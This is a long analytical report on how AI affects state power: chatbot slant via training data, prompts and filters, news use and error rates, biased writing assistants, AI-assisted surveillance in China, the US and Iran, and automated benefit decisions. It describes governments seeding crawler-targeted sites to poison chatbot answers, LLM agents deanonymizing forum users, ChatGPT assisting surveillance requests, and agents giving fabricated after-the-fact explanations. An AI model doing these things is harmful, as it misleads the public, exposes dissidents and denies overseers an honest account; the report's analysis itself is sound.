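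Two months earlier, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) had reported researchers' findings that chatbots cite such material, and asked whether language models were becoming a target of hybrid warfare. A government could go further and build websites mainly for crawlers and search tools, with hardly any need for human readers. These sites would have the best chance of influencing chatbots' answers on a subject that few other sites cover, such as an alleged crime in a small town, because a search would return little to contradict them. Pages about a well-reported war would compete with thousands of others.

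### The final filter and what outsiders can detect

Some providers run separate software that checks requests or finished answers and can substitute a refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports how models responded to questions about political figures in several languages. Gemini, used through its ordinary interface, refused more often overall than most other models because of its safety filters, which resembles a company avoiding politics. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, the language of their home audience, and less often in other languages.

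Governments can press AI companies to change their filters and their training text at the same time. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, during which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and two other companies improved their software for recognising and blocking politically sensitive content.

Whether a restriction affects people abroad depends partly on where it is applied. Liu and colleagues explain that a filter in a provider's service affects only that service, while a restriction trained into a model is copied along with the model. Their experiments could not distinguish between the two, but the greater reluctance to discuss China also appeared in open-weight models.

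| Step | Who can change it | How outsiders can test it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Developers, and governments or publishers whose pages they copy | Search open collections, or compare answers across languages | The contents of private collections |
| Post-training | Developers, sometimes under legal orders | Change one detail of a question, such as the country | Whether post-training or another step caused the difference |
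| System prompt | The operator, or an employee with access | Read published prompts and repeat the same questions every day | Small changes in a secret prompt |
| Web search | The provider, and anyone whose pages the search finds | Check the links in an answer | Relevant pages that the search left out |
| Final filter | The provider | Compare the service with the same model running elsewhere | Filters on models that nobody else can run |

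Most of these tests need large numbers of answers. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers cannot count refusals the way they count deleted posts, because conversations are private. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a 2026 paper on adjustable chatbot behaviour, adds that outsiders know little about how often providers change their settings. A monitoring group could catch a change only if it had already been asking the same political questions, because it would need earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

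### How many people get news from chatbots

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. It found that 10% now use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. In the youngest age group 17% use them, compared with 5% in the oldest. Many more people still get news from older channels. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news websites and apps.

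The 10% covers only standalone chatbots, so it leaves out people who read an AI summary above their search results. Google restricts these summaries for breaking news but shows them for background questions, which readers ask to find out who caused a crisis. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026), a Polish analysis of how AI distorts news, cites expert guesses that about 20% of Google's answers may already be AI-generated.

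Chatbots also make many mistakes with news. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) describes a study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

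Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If the four chatbots answered equal numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The full report by the EBU and BBC also shows that in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% within the year. The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and want regulators to act. But their criteria, such as whether an answer names the right source, are fairly easy for others to apply. Markowska reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 got similar results.

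The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. Developers have released several generations of models since those figures came out, and error rates may have changed a good deal.

A chatbot that gets dates and sources wrong at random misinforms people without pushing them all in one direction, as a slanted one would. Random errors matter here mainly because they show how much readers would need to check. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so fewer than half of these users say they regularly look at it.

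A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. A government that could influence the chatbots there could affect what people think of the remaining independent newspapers without interfering with the newspapers themselves.

### Machine-written text and slanted writing assistants

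Many people encounter a model's views in text published under a person's name. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) says hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft or polish their writing, including in politics, law and academia. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. A single percentage for how much published text is written by AI would mean little, because so much of it combines human and AI writing. For example, if a councillor writes an article and an AI system rewrites half the sentences, the article can't be classed as simply human-written or AI-written.

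Text written with AI help can also mislead. The paper on writing assistance deals with how such help changes readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions. If the same tool softens or sharpens thousands of letters to a newspaper, readers may get a wrong idea of what their neighbours think.

AI writing assistants may also change the views of the people who use them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in the posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

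Two larger experiments, with 2,582 participants, used biased autocomplete suggestions on subjects including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, close to the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with a chatbot.

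Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that views shifted even among people who ignored the AI's autocomplete suggestions. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or any change in their own views. Particle.news reports that warnings about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce the effect.

The researchers measured attitudes right after the writing task, when any effect is likely to be largest, and they deliberately made the assistant one-sided. Commercial assistants may have a much weaker slant or none. But writing assistants avoid the main difficulty of political campaigning with chatbots, which is getting people to talk to one. Someone who uses autocomplete to write an email has no reason to expect a political discussion.

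### Control and convergence

The owner of an AI system can control its answers by ordering a slant. But if many people ask a few similar models, their views may also grow more alike without anyone ordering it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) provides an example. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises the result as Indian participants describing their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms when they wrote with AI suggestions, though nothing suggests that a developer wanted this.

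A well-meant setting can have a similar effect. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical provider that makes its chatbot more soothing in political conversations. If anger about policing had been labelled abusive more often than anger about taxes in the training data, the setting would tone down complaints about the police and leave complaints about taxes unchanged.

Comparing models from different owners helps to distinguish convergence from control. Rival companies' models should give similar answers if they are converging, and answers that suit each owner or government if they are controlled. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. The results differed between models from China, Russia, Arabic countries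 and the West, and between languages. Even American models differed significantly from one another over progressive values. This is evidence against full convergence, though some of the differences may not be deliberate. Rozado's finding that most chat models leaned the same way in 2024 is some evidence for convergence.

The Chinese newspaper articles in training data fall between the two. The state controlled them but presumably wrote them for human readers, and their effect on foreign models may have been unintended at first. Waight and colleagues warn that it could become deliberate, since governments now have a stronger incentive to use their media to influence models.

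Some models may also adapt to each user. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a 2026 study of Brazilian politics, describes personalised echo chambers in which a model's answers follow the user's politics. That would make it harder to give a whole population the same account of a crisis, but people would also be less likely to hear that their own account is wrong.

### What limits an owner's control

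Competition between AI companies does more to prevent any one of them from controlling what the public is told than to prevent their models from converging on the same views, because rivals may train on much the same web pages. The differences that Buyl and colleagues found mean that users who dislike one model's politics can try another. Within two days, public attention to the Grok case led xAI to give an explanation and promise to publish its prompts. But users won't leave over a slant they haven't noticed, and a government can remove the alternatives. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the domestic services that remain answer to the same regulator.

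China's control over what AI models say is still uneven. Refusal rates in Pan and Xu's test ranged from 10% to 60%, and Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around. A determined user can rephrase a refused question. Liu and colleagues draw on earlier censorship research suggesting that this may not trouble a government much, because small obstacles put off most people.

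Open-weight models let people keep a copy that no company can quietly change. Researchers can examine it, and Rozado's experiment suggests that a small group could retrain it to shift its political leanings. These freedoms mostly benefit people with technical skill. A school that installs a free Chinese model for homework help would probably not test what it refuses to say about Tibet, so students would be subject to any restrictions built into the model.

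Independent media are the strongest check at present, since almost everyone who uses a chatbot for news has other sources as well. If a chatbot gave a false account of an election, television reports and newspapers would contradict it. But the media's position is weakening. Only 37% of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since 2015, and the EBU complains that chatbots hide the bylines and editorial principles by which readers judge reporting. Models also depend on the same press for training text and search results, so where a government controls the newspapers, a chatbot may repeat their view to people who wanted a second opinion.

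Only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, but 44% of chatbot users do, compared with 17% of non-users. Much of the distrust is therefore among people who would not get slanted news from a chatbot anyway, so distrust protects fewer people than it first appears to. Chatbot users who click through are more likely than search or social media users to do so to verify a story, which is somewhat reassuring. But people who would never ask a chatbot for news may still let one complete their sentences, which could also expose them to slant.

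## What AI adds to state surveillance

A government can slant the news for everyone without knowing what any particular person thinks, but to stop people who disagree from organising, it has to find them. To do so it must collect records, link them to named people, interpret them, rank people by how suspicious they look, and act on the ranking. Language models have greatly cut the cost of interpretation. Collection was already cheap before them, and checking whether a suspicion is correct still mostly takes people.

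### Linking records to a person

Phones, bank cards and cameras record ordinary life whether or not anyone wants to study the records. China had 176 million surveillance cameras in public and private spaces in 2016, according to a market estimate cited in Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Police can't do much with a record until they know who it is about. If everyone has to show an identity card to get a phone number, a database search is enough to identify a phone's owner.

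Writing under a pseudonym used to offer more protection, because identifying the writer took hours. An investigator could compare details the writer had let slip, such as a job, town or hobby, with public profiles, but this was worth doing only for important targets. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do the same work. They summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, removed names and links, and let the agent search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, and made no guess in 86. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

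All 338 users had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages, which let the researchers check the answers. People who do that are probably less careful than people with something to hide. A harder task was matching Reddit users across different film forums. When the method was set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found only 2.8% of the true matches. Lermen and colleagues say the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at much lower cost. Casual critics of a government have therefore lost more protection than careful dissidents, whom the police might have investigated by hand anyway.

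### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Interpretation means working out what a record shows about someone. If someone proposes "a picnic on Sunday" in a message, a keyword filter cannot determine whether they mean lunch or a demonstration. A language model can read the rest of the conversation, which often makes the meaning clear.

Suppose a state holds the messages and posts of 10 million people, who each produce 100,000 tokens (word pieces) a month, or roughly 75,000 English words. At $2 per million tokens, a model could read all one trillion tokens for $2 million a month, or 20 cents per person. A human who reads 250 words a minute would need five hours to read one person's monthly text, so the state would need more than 300,000 full-time readers to cover everyone.

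The price of $2 per million tokens is an assumption, and the monthly bill is proportional to it. At 20 cents the bill would be $200,000, and at $10 it would be $10 million. Any of these sums is small for a national government. The estimate leaves out storage, video, and running a second model on difficult cases, but including them would not make 300,000 human readers necessary again.

A more serious gap is that the state may not have the text. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so police have to seize or hack a phone to see it. They can also treat the use of encryption as a warning sign. The police app that Human Rights Watch examined in Xinjiang, in north-west China, labels 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

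Language models may also make it easier to build surveillance systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave usable guidance in response to 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. One request was for a facial recognition system that could process 500 camera feeds at once. A written design would be useful to a police force without engineers, but turning it into a working camera network would take much more work.

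### Why most flags are wrong

Once a system has interpreted the records, it ranks people and flags those above some threshold. Suppose it covers 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are planning something the government wants to stop. Even if the system detects 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, it flags 900 real targets and 99,990 other people. More than 99% of the people it flags are therefore innocent of any such plan.

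A stricter threshold reduces the false flags but misses more targets. The detection and error rates below are invented to show the pattern.

| Detection rate and false flag rate | Targets found | Targets missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 1% | 900 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 60% and 0.1% | 600 | 400 | 9,999 | 5.7% |
| 30% and 0.01% | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 23% |

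Someone then has to check which flags are correct. If the state produces a new list every month and each check takes one working day, the 100,890 flags in the top row would require about 5,000 investigators. At an assumed $2,000 a month each, they would cost $10 million, five times as much as the reading. At five minutes a file, about 53 officials could check the whole list, but five minutes is rarely enough to learn whether someone is planning a protest. The state must therefore pay for many investigators, accept superficial checks, or act on unchecked flags.

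Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes researchers' conclusion that users of Lavender, the Israeli military's system for identifying militants, could act on its recommendations without significant human review. Israel disputes similar accounts of its targeting in Gaza.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that no amount of processing power can remove it. That is right as long as errors remain, but the paper understates how much a second check can help. A second test with the same error rates, based on different evidence, would leave 810 real targets and about 1,000 other people flagged, so almost half the remaining flags would be right. A second model that reads the same messages would help less, because it would probably misunderstand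 many of the same jokes.

When Lermen and colleagues linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, a simple search found 4.4% of the true matches at 99% precision, and adding a model that reasoned about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%. Who owns an account is a fact, and the researchers could check it. Whether someone will organise a protest next month is harder to predict, and if the police detain her first, nobody ever learns whether the prediction was right.

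The arithmetic also restrains only a government that minds detaining the wrong people.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

Since late 2016, the Chinese government has carried out mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that connects officers to the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The two organizations could see the app's instructions to officers but had no access to the central system.

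The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones, and seems to draw on parcel deliveries as well. It links the data to each person's identity number and flags what it treats as abnormal, such as high electricity use or a phone registered to someone else. Much of this appears to work by simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the platform sends an officer to investigate. Officers visit homes, question people, search phones and enter what they find in the app, which also scores them on how well they complete these tasks.

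Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps.

According to a leaked Xinjiang Party Committee document, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. After checks, officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", criminally detained 706 and put 2,096 under surveillance. They were "temporarily unable" to detain another 5,508. If officials meant to detain those people later, about 90% of the flags led to a decision to lock someone up. The Irish Times' *China Cables* interprets the figures the same way. According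 to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the leaked documents, the Chinese government told the Guardian that they were "pure fabrication and fake news".

This high rate does not mean the platform was accurate. Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the platform looked for have no clear connection with terrorism, and it quotes an official slogan that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Officials had far more to fear from releasing someone the platform had flagged than from detaining an innocent person. Under these conditions, human reviewers could mostly just confirm the platform's results.

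Outsiders don't know how the central system weighs its data, whether it now uses more advanced AI, or how closely it connects with police databases elsewhere in China. The camps filled up years before today's language models existed. The authorities relied on basic rules and a great deal of labour, including some 200,000 officials and state employees they had sent since 2014 to visit and monitor people. Language models could replace some of that labour, but the authorities were willing to pay for it and managed without them.

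### Finding people to deport in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, a tool made by the data company Palantir, to decide where to look for people it might deport. 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, based on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony, reports that the tool shows potential targets on a map, opens a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that the department's data include records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. People who gave their address to get medical care may therefore have helped ICE find them.

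404 Media later published a version of the tool's manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App* summarises that reporting. An officer filters people by categories such as criminal record or location, draws a shape on the map and selects several targets inside it. The address score runs from 0 to 100. In a deposition about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer said agents had used the tool to find "target-rich" areas.

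The software links records and ranks addresses, while officers choose the area and make the arrests. It does not need to predict who might become a threat, because ICE already has a list of people it wants. However, agents who go to a street because many targets live there will also meet neighbours who are not on any list. Outsiders do not know how often a high-scoring address is wrong, or how many people agents stop in these areas who they were not looking for.

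Other tools help officers identify people on the spot. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, describes agents photographing protesters with an app that the Department of Homeland Security says can "determine or verify" who they are. She also describes border towers that detect movement, assess whether it is likely to be a person, and alert agents. The department has not classified the tools as high-impact because, it says, a human always reviews the AI's output. Froude, an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, objects that agents review only what a tower reports, so they have nothing to review if it misses someone or ignores a movement.

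### Iran's street cameras

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair and bodies. The offence is visible, so the system does not have to infer intent. The state still needs someone to identify and punish the women the cameras detect. It is unclear how accurate the cameras are, and how many punishments result from them rather than from police on the street.

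Many women kept going out uncovered, though the cameras may well have frightened some into covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

### Does surveillance AI strengthen autocrats?

The best quantitative evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts. Police in areas with more unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. Simply comparing unrest in areas with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, because the areas with the most AI would tend to be those that already had the most unrest.

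To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Some local weather makes protest more likely, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They compared how much such weather increased unrest in prefectures (the level of government below a province) whose police had already bought a lot of AI and in those whose police had bought little. Where police had one standard deviation more AI than average, which is more than most prefectures had, the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. Where they also had more high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that the ability to recognise people in the pictures suppressed unrest.

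Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest either. This makes it less likely that the result for police AI arose because the prefectures with more of it were richer or better run. But police did not buy AI at random, and those who bought it may have changed their methods in other ways. The basic result for AI without cameras is also statistically weak. It is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level with a control for population.

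News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. If police with more AI were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show the same pattern. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in political sensitivity.

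The study found that AI made local repression more effective, apparently with fewer new recruits, but it does not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Two years after winning a contract from police in an area with recent unrest, an AI company had produced about 49% more software and was three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments can therefore buy technology that Chinese police departments helped to fund.

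The finding is compatible with the problem of false flags, because facial recognition mainly identifies people who have already turned up somewhere. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at this. But they doubt that it can pick out future opponents from a whole population, and *AI-tocracy* offers no evidence that it can.

### Poor data and frightened officials

Prediction depends on data about what people think, but people living under repression learn to hide it. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Using an AI experiment and censorship data from China, he found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. More data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023),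 which discusses Yang's work, explains that the data record what Chinese citizens are prepared to say in public after decades of censorship rather than what they believe.

Yang found that data from freer countries improve AI's ability to censor. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that posts on X or Facebook contain the kind of political talk that Chinese platforms lack, but differ in language and style. Chinese users also keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the filters. All of this evidence concerns censorship. Police who can read private messages would have more candid material than censors who see only public posts, unless people became just as cautious in private.

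Officials distort the data too. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials underreport trouble when their superiors demand stability, and exaggerate threats when superiors demand vigilance. The June 2017 bulletin from Xinjiang contains signs of this pressure. It listed faults such as dead people whose documents were still in use and phones registered under false names, and criticized a fearful mood and "mediocre handling" among those doing the checks. Yet it told officials to treat anyone who was hard to check as an even greater risk, rather than concluding that the platform should flag fewer people.

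Officials sometimes misuse a working system. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and a red one could keep them at home. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The officials already knew who was angry, so they didn't need an algorithm to predict who would protest. The codes let them stop people without sending police to their homes.

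China's surveillance did not prevent the demonstrations against its pandemic restrictions later that year, in which people held up blank sheets of paper. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* says the movement grew over months despite heavy online censorship and monitoring. The government then lifted most of the restrictions, but it also detained or pressured some protesters. Nobody had predicted the protests, but recognising faces afterwards was enough to find these people.

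A surveillance system that predicts badly can still keep people quiet if they believe it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching. They think the fear wears off as people see the system fail, and the protests in China and Iran give that view some support. Until then, frightened people keep their complaints to themselves, and their rulers may mistake this silence for consent.

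## How administrative decisions pass from officials to machines

Most people deal with the state as applicants, taxpayers or patients rather than as suspects, and they need it to decide their cases. An office takes in a claim, compares it with other records, selects some for checks, assesses what each person is due, decides, sends a notice and pays. Software can settle the outcome at any of these stages, even if an official signs every decision.

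### One claim from intake to payment

Suppose a cleaner applies for a monthly benefit that depends on her income. Her employer pays her £1,200 every four weeks, or thirteen times a year, so in one month of the year she gets paid twice.

TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* describes a tender by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a phone system that works out what callers want, routes them to the right person and steers some of them to self-service. Suppose a woman phones such a system to ask whether she qualifies for a benefit. An automated voice asks what she earned last month, and when she answers £2,400, it sends her a link to a page about income limits. She concludes that she earns too much and gives up without making a claim, so no official has refused her.

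If she does apply, software compares her form with payroll and bank records. The income on her form is much lower than in last month's payroll entries, so the official who opens the file sees a discrepancy before anything else about her. British banks will now do some similar matching. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, the Department for Work and Pensions announces its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or too long a stay abroad, and says that a flag does not indicate fraud.

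The discrepancy raises the cleaner's risk score, and the office selects her claim for a check. She has fourteen days to send payslips and bank statements. If she misses the deadline, the official who closes her claim is applying the rule correctly, but she faced that deadline because of her score.

During the assessment, the official has to enter how often she is paid, but the menu offers only "weekly" and "monthly", so he picks "monthly". The program then treats one unusual month as typical, as with the tenant whose back wages arrived all at once, and proposes a refusal. If he accepts it, the program adds a standard sentence to the letter, "your income is above the limit". She cannot tell from this that the office used a month with two paydays. Even if he overrides the refusal, the payment software may hold back the money because nobody has cleared the original discrepancy.

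A promise that a human makes every final decision doesn't cover the phone call, the matching, the selection or the held payment, any of which can leave the cleaner without money.

### How discretion moves to designers

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes. The best-known account of how computers change it is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, a 2002 article by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis. It starts with officials who meet the public, such as a caseworker who hears a cleaner explain her paydays and judges what her income really is. When offices computerise their files, officials work at screens, where they enter the data the program requires and receive a proposed decision, so they have less room for judgement. Eventually the system handles routine cases by itself, and the remaining staff build it,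 manage it or answer questions from the public.

Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. A roadside camera photographs a speeding car, a computer looks up the owner, and a fine goes out by post. No police officer is there to hear that the driver was taking a child to hospital. Whoever set the speed that triggers the camera exercised discretion earlier, and that choice applies to every driver. Bovens and Zouridis recognised that such systems can treat people more equally, but they worried that the people who turn a statute into code make choices that belong to legislators, without the controls that legislators face. In the cleaner's case, whoever left "every four weeks" off the menu affected the claims of everyone paid that way.

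Designers can have this power even where officials still handle every case. The US Social Security Administration requires examiners to use its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide a disability claim. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT uses a series of screens and required fields to take examiners through the five steps that regulations set for deciding whether someone is disabled. The software determines which options examiners see and the order in which they consider the evidence. It then produces a standard explanation from their entries, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision and a key part of what judges read later.

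In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency changed the software, but not the regulation, to stop examiners from "inadvertently" using a provision called Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency may well have been right, since "inadvertently" suggests that examiners had been misapplying the rule, and one update could correct the mistake in every office at once. But an agency could use the same method to block lawful reasoning that it found inconvenient. The written explanation of the decision would then omit that reasoning, and a judge could not tell whether the examiner had rejected it or the software had never offered it.

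Talbert, a data scientist, is writing commentary and gives no figure for how many disability claims were decided differently. His evidence on immigration detention is stronger. ICE removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk assessment software could make, and one study he cites estimated that this cut releases by half. In that case too, the agency changed the software without formally changing the rules.

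Paper forms have always steered the officials who fill them in, but an examiner can write in the margin of a paper form. Software with a required field may not let her continue until she picks one of the listed answers. Talbert would reserve public consultation for mandatory tools that both restrict lawful reasoning in decisions about people's rights and write the record that courts rely on, rather than extend it to every software update.

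### Fixed rules, risk scores and agents

Bovens and Zouridis wrote about software that applies explicit rules written by its designers. The designers of a risk score choose which past cases to use and which outcome to predict, but a statistical procedure calculates how much each factor counts. The designers of a language-model agent give it instructions in ordinary language and cannot list in advance everything it might do.

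| | Fixed rules | Risk score | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Specified facts, such as income and household size | Facts about the case, weighted by patterns in past cases | Instructions, letters, documents and data from other software |
| What comes out | An amount, or a yes or no | A number that ranks the case | Text and actions, such as a drafted refusal or a stopped payment |
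| The same file twice | The same result | The same result until someone changes the model | Possibly a different result |
| Who can explain the result | Anyone who can read the rules and the data | Developers, who can usually say which factors raised the score but not whether it is right about this person | Nobody with certainty, though logs show which files it opened and what it did |

Fixed rules that accept only "weekly" or "monthly" pay would get the cleaner's income wrong, but an inspector could find the missing menu option and correct the result for everyone affected. A risk score might be high because people with irregular pay had more errors in the past, but that doesn't show whether her own form is correct. An agent would have an advantage over the fixed rules because it could read her payslips, notice that the dates are four weeks apart and calculate the right income.

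The agent could also misread a payslip and write a fluent letter defending the mistake. If an official asks why it refused the claim, it generates a new explanation, which may not describe what caused the refusal. An office can limit this risk by using a language model only to extract the pay dates, showing them to the official next to the payslip, and leaving the calculation to fixed rules.

### The UAE's plan for agents

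The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious use of AI agents of any government considered here. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that within two years half of the government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it.

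On 12 May the team was still identifying the project's requirements, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), although the stated aim was still for AI to make decisions independently. Eight days later the government launched its first four agents, for tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them in much more modest terms than the April announcement. The tax agent improves data checking and the customer service agent finds information for human staff, but neither is described as deciding what anyone owes or receives.

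Official statements then put more emphasis on people. In June the minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, said that agentic AI "does not replace people" (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*). At the same event, his ministry set a target of converting 75% of its own operations. By August an official was using the motto "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). The motto doesn't specify which decisions a human must make, or whether that person must look at the case first.

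Results are hard to find. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, says that federal bodies had 90 days from a workshop in June to launch one redesigned service each, so the first should have appeared around mid-September. In late November the cabinet approved a strategy for the whole project. Its targets, listed in Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*, include halving the time government operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of their output by 90%. Gokulan gives no figures for what the existing agents have achieved. A public assistant called Mira is due in March 2027.

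The government could also meet the 50% target in very different ways. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at a finance company, who considers the target achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still hinder fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Ministers whose performance assessments depend on adoption have a reason to prefer the easier definition, but also a reason to remove human checks that slow a service down. The assessments could therefore encourage either superficial or genuine automation.

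The plan also covers writing rules. Zawya reports that the ministry's targets include spending less time on policies and legislation, and Dubai Protocol quotes Sheikh Mohammed as saying that AI already helps design policies. Neither source names a rule that a language model has drafted, so this is still only an announcement. An error in a draft law would matter more than an error in one person's file. If a law defined income as "wages received in a calendar month", the cleaner's problem would be in the statute itself, and any official or programmer who followed it would get her case wrong.

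### Choosing which claims to review in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is trialling a machine-learning model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. The reviews check whether claimants are getting the right amount of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department says a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

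The department says these reviews have saved £1.7 billion, but that figure is for the review programme and is not evidence that the model works. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

A good model would help many of these people. If it doubled the share of reviews that find an error to 42%, DWP could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. To check whether it does, DWP would also need to review some randomly chosen claims. Otherwise it would miss errors in claims the model ranked as safe.

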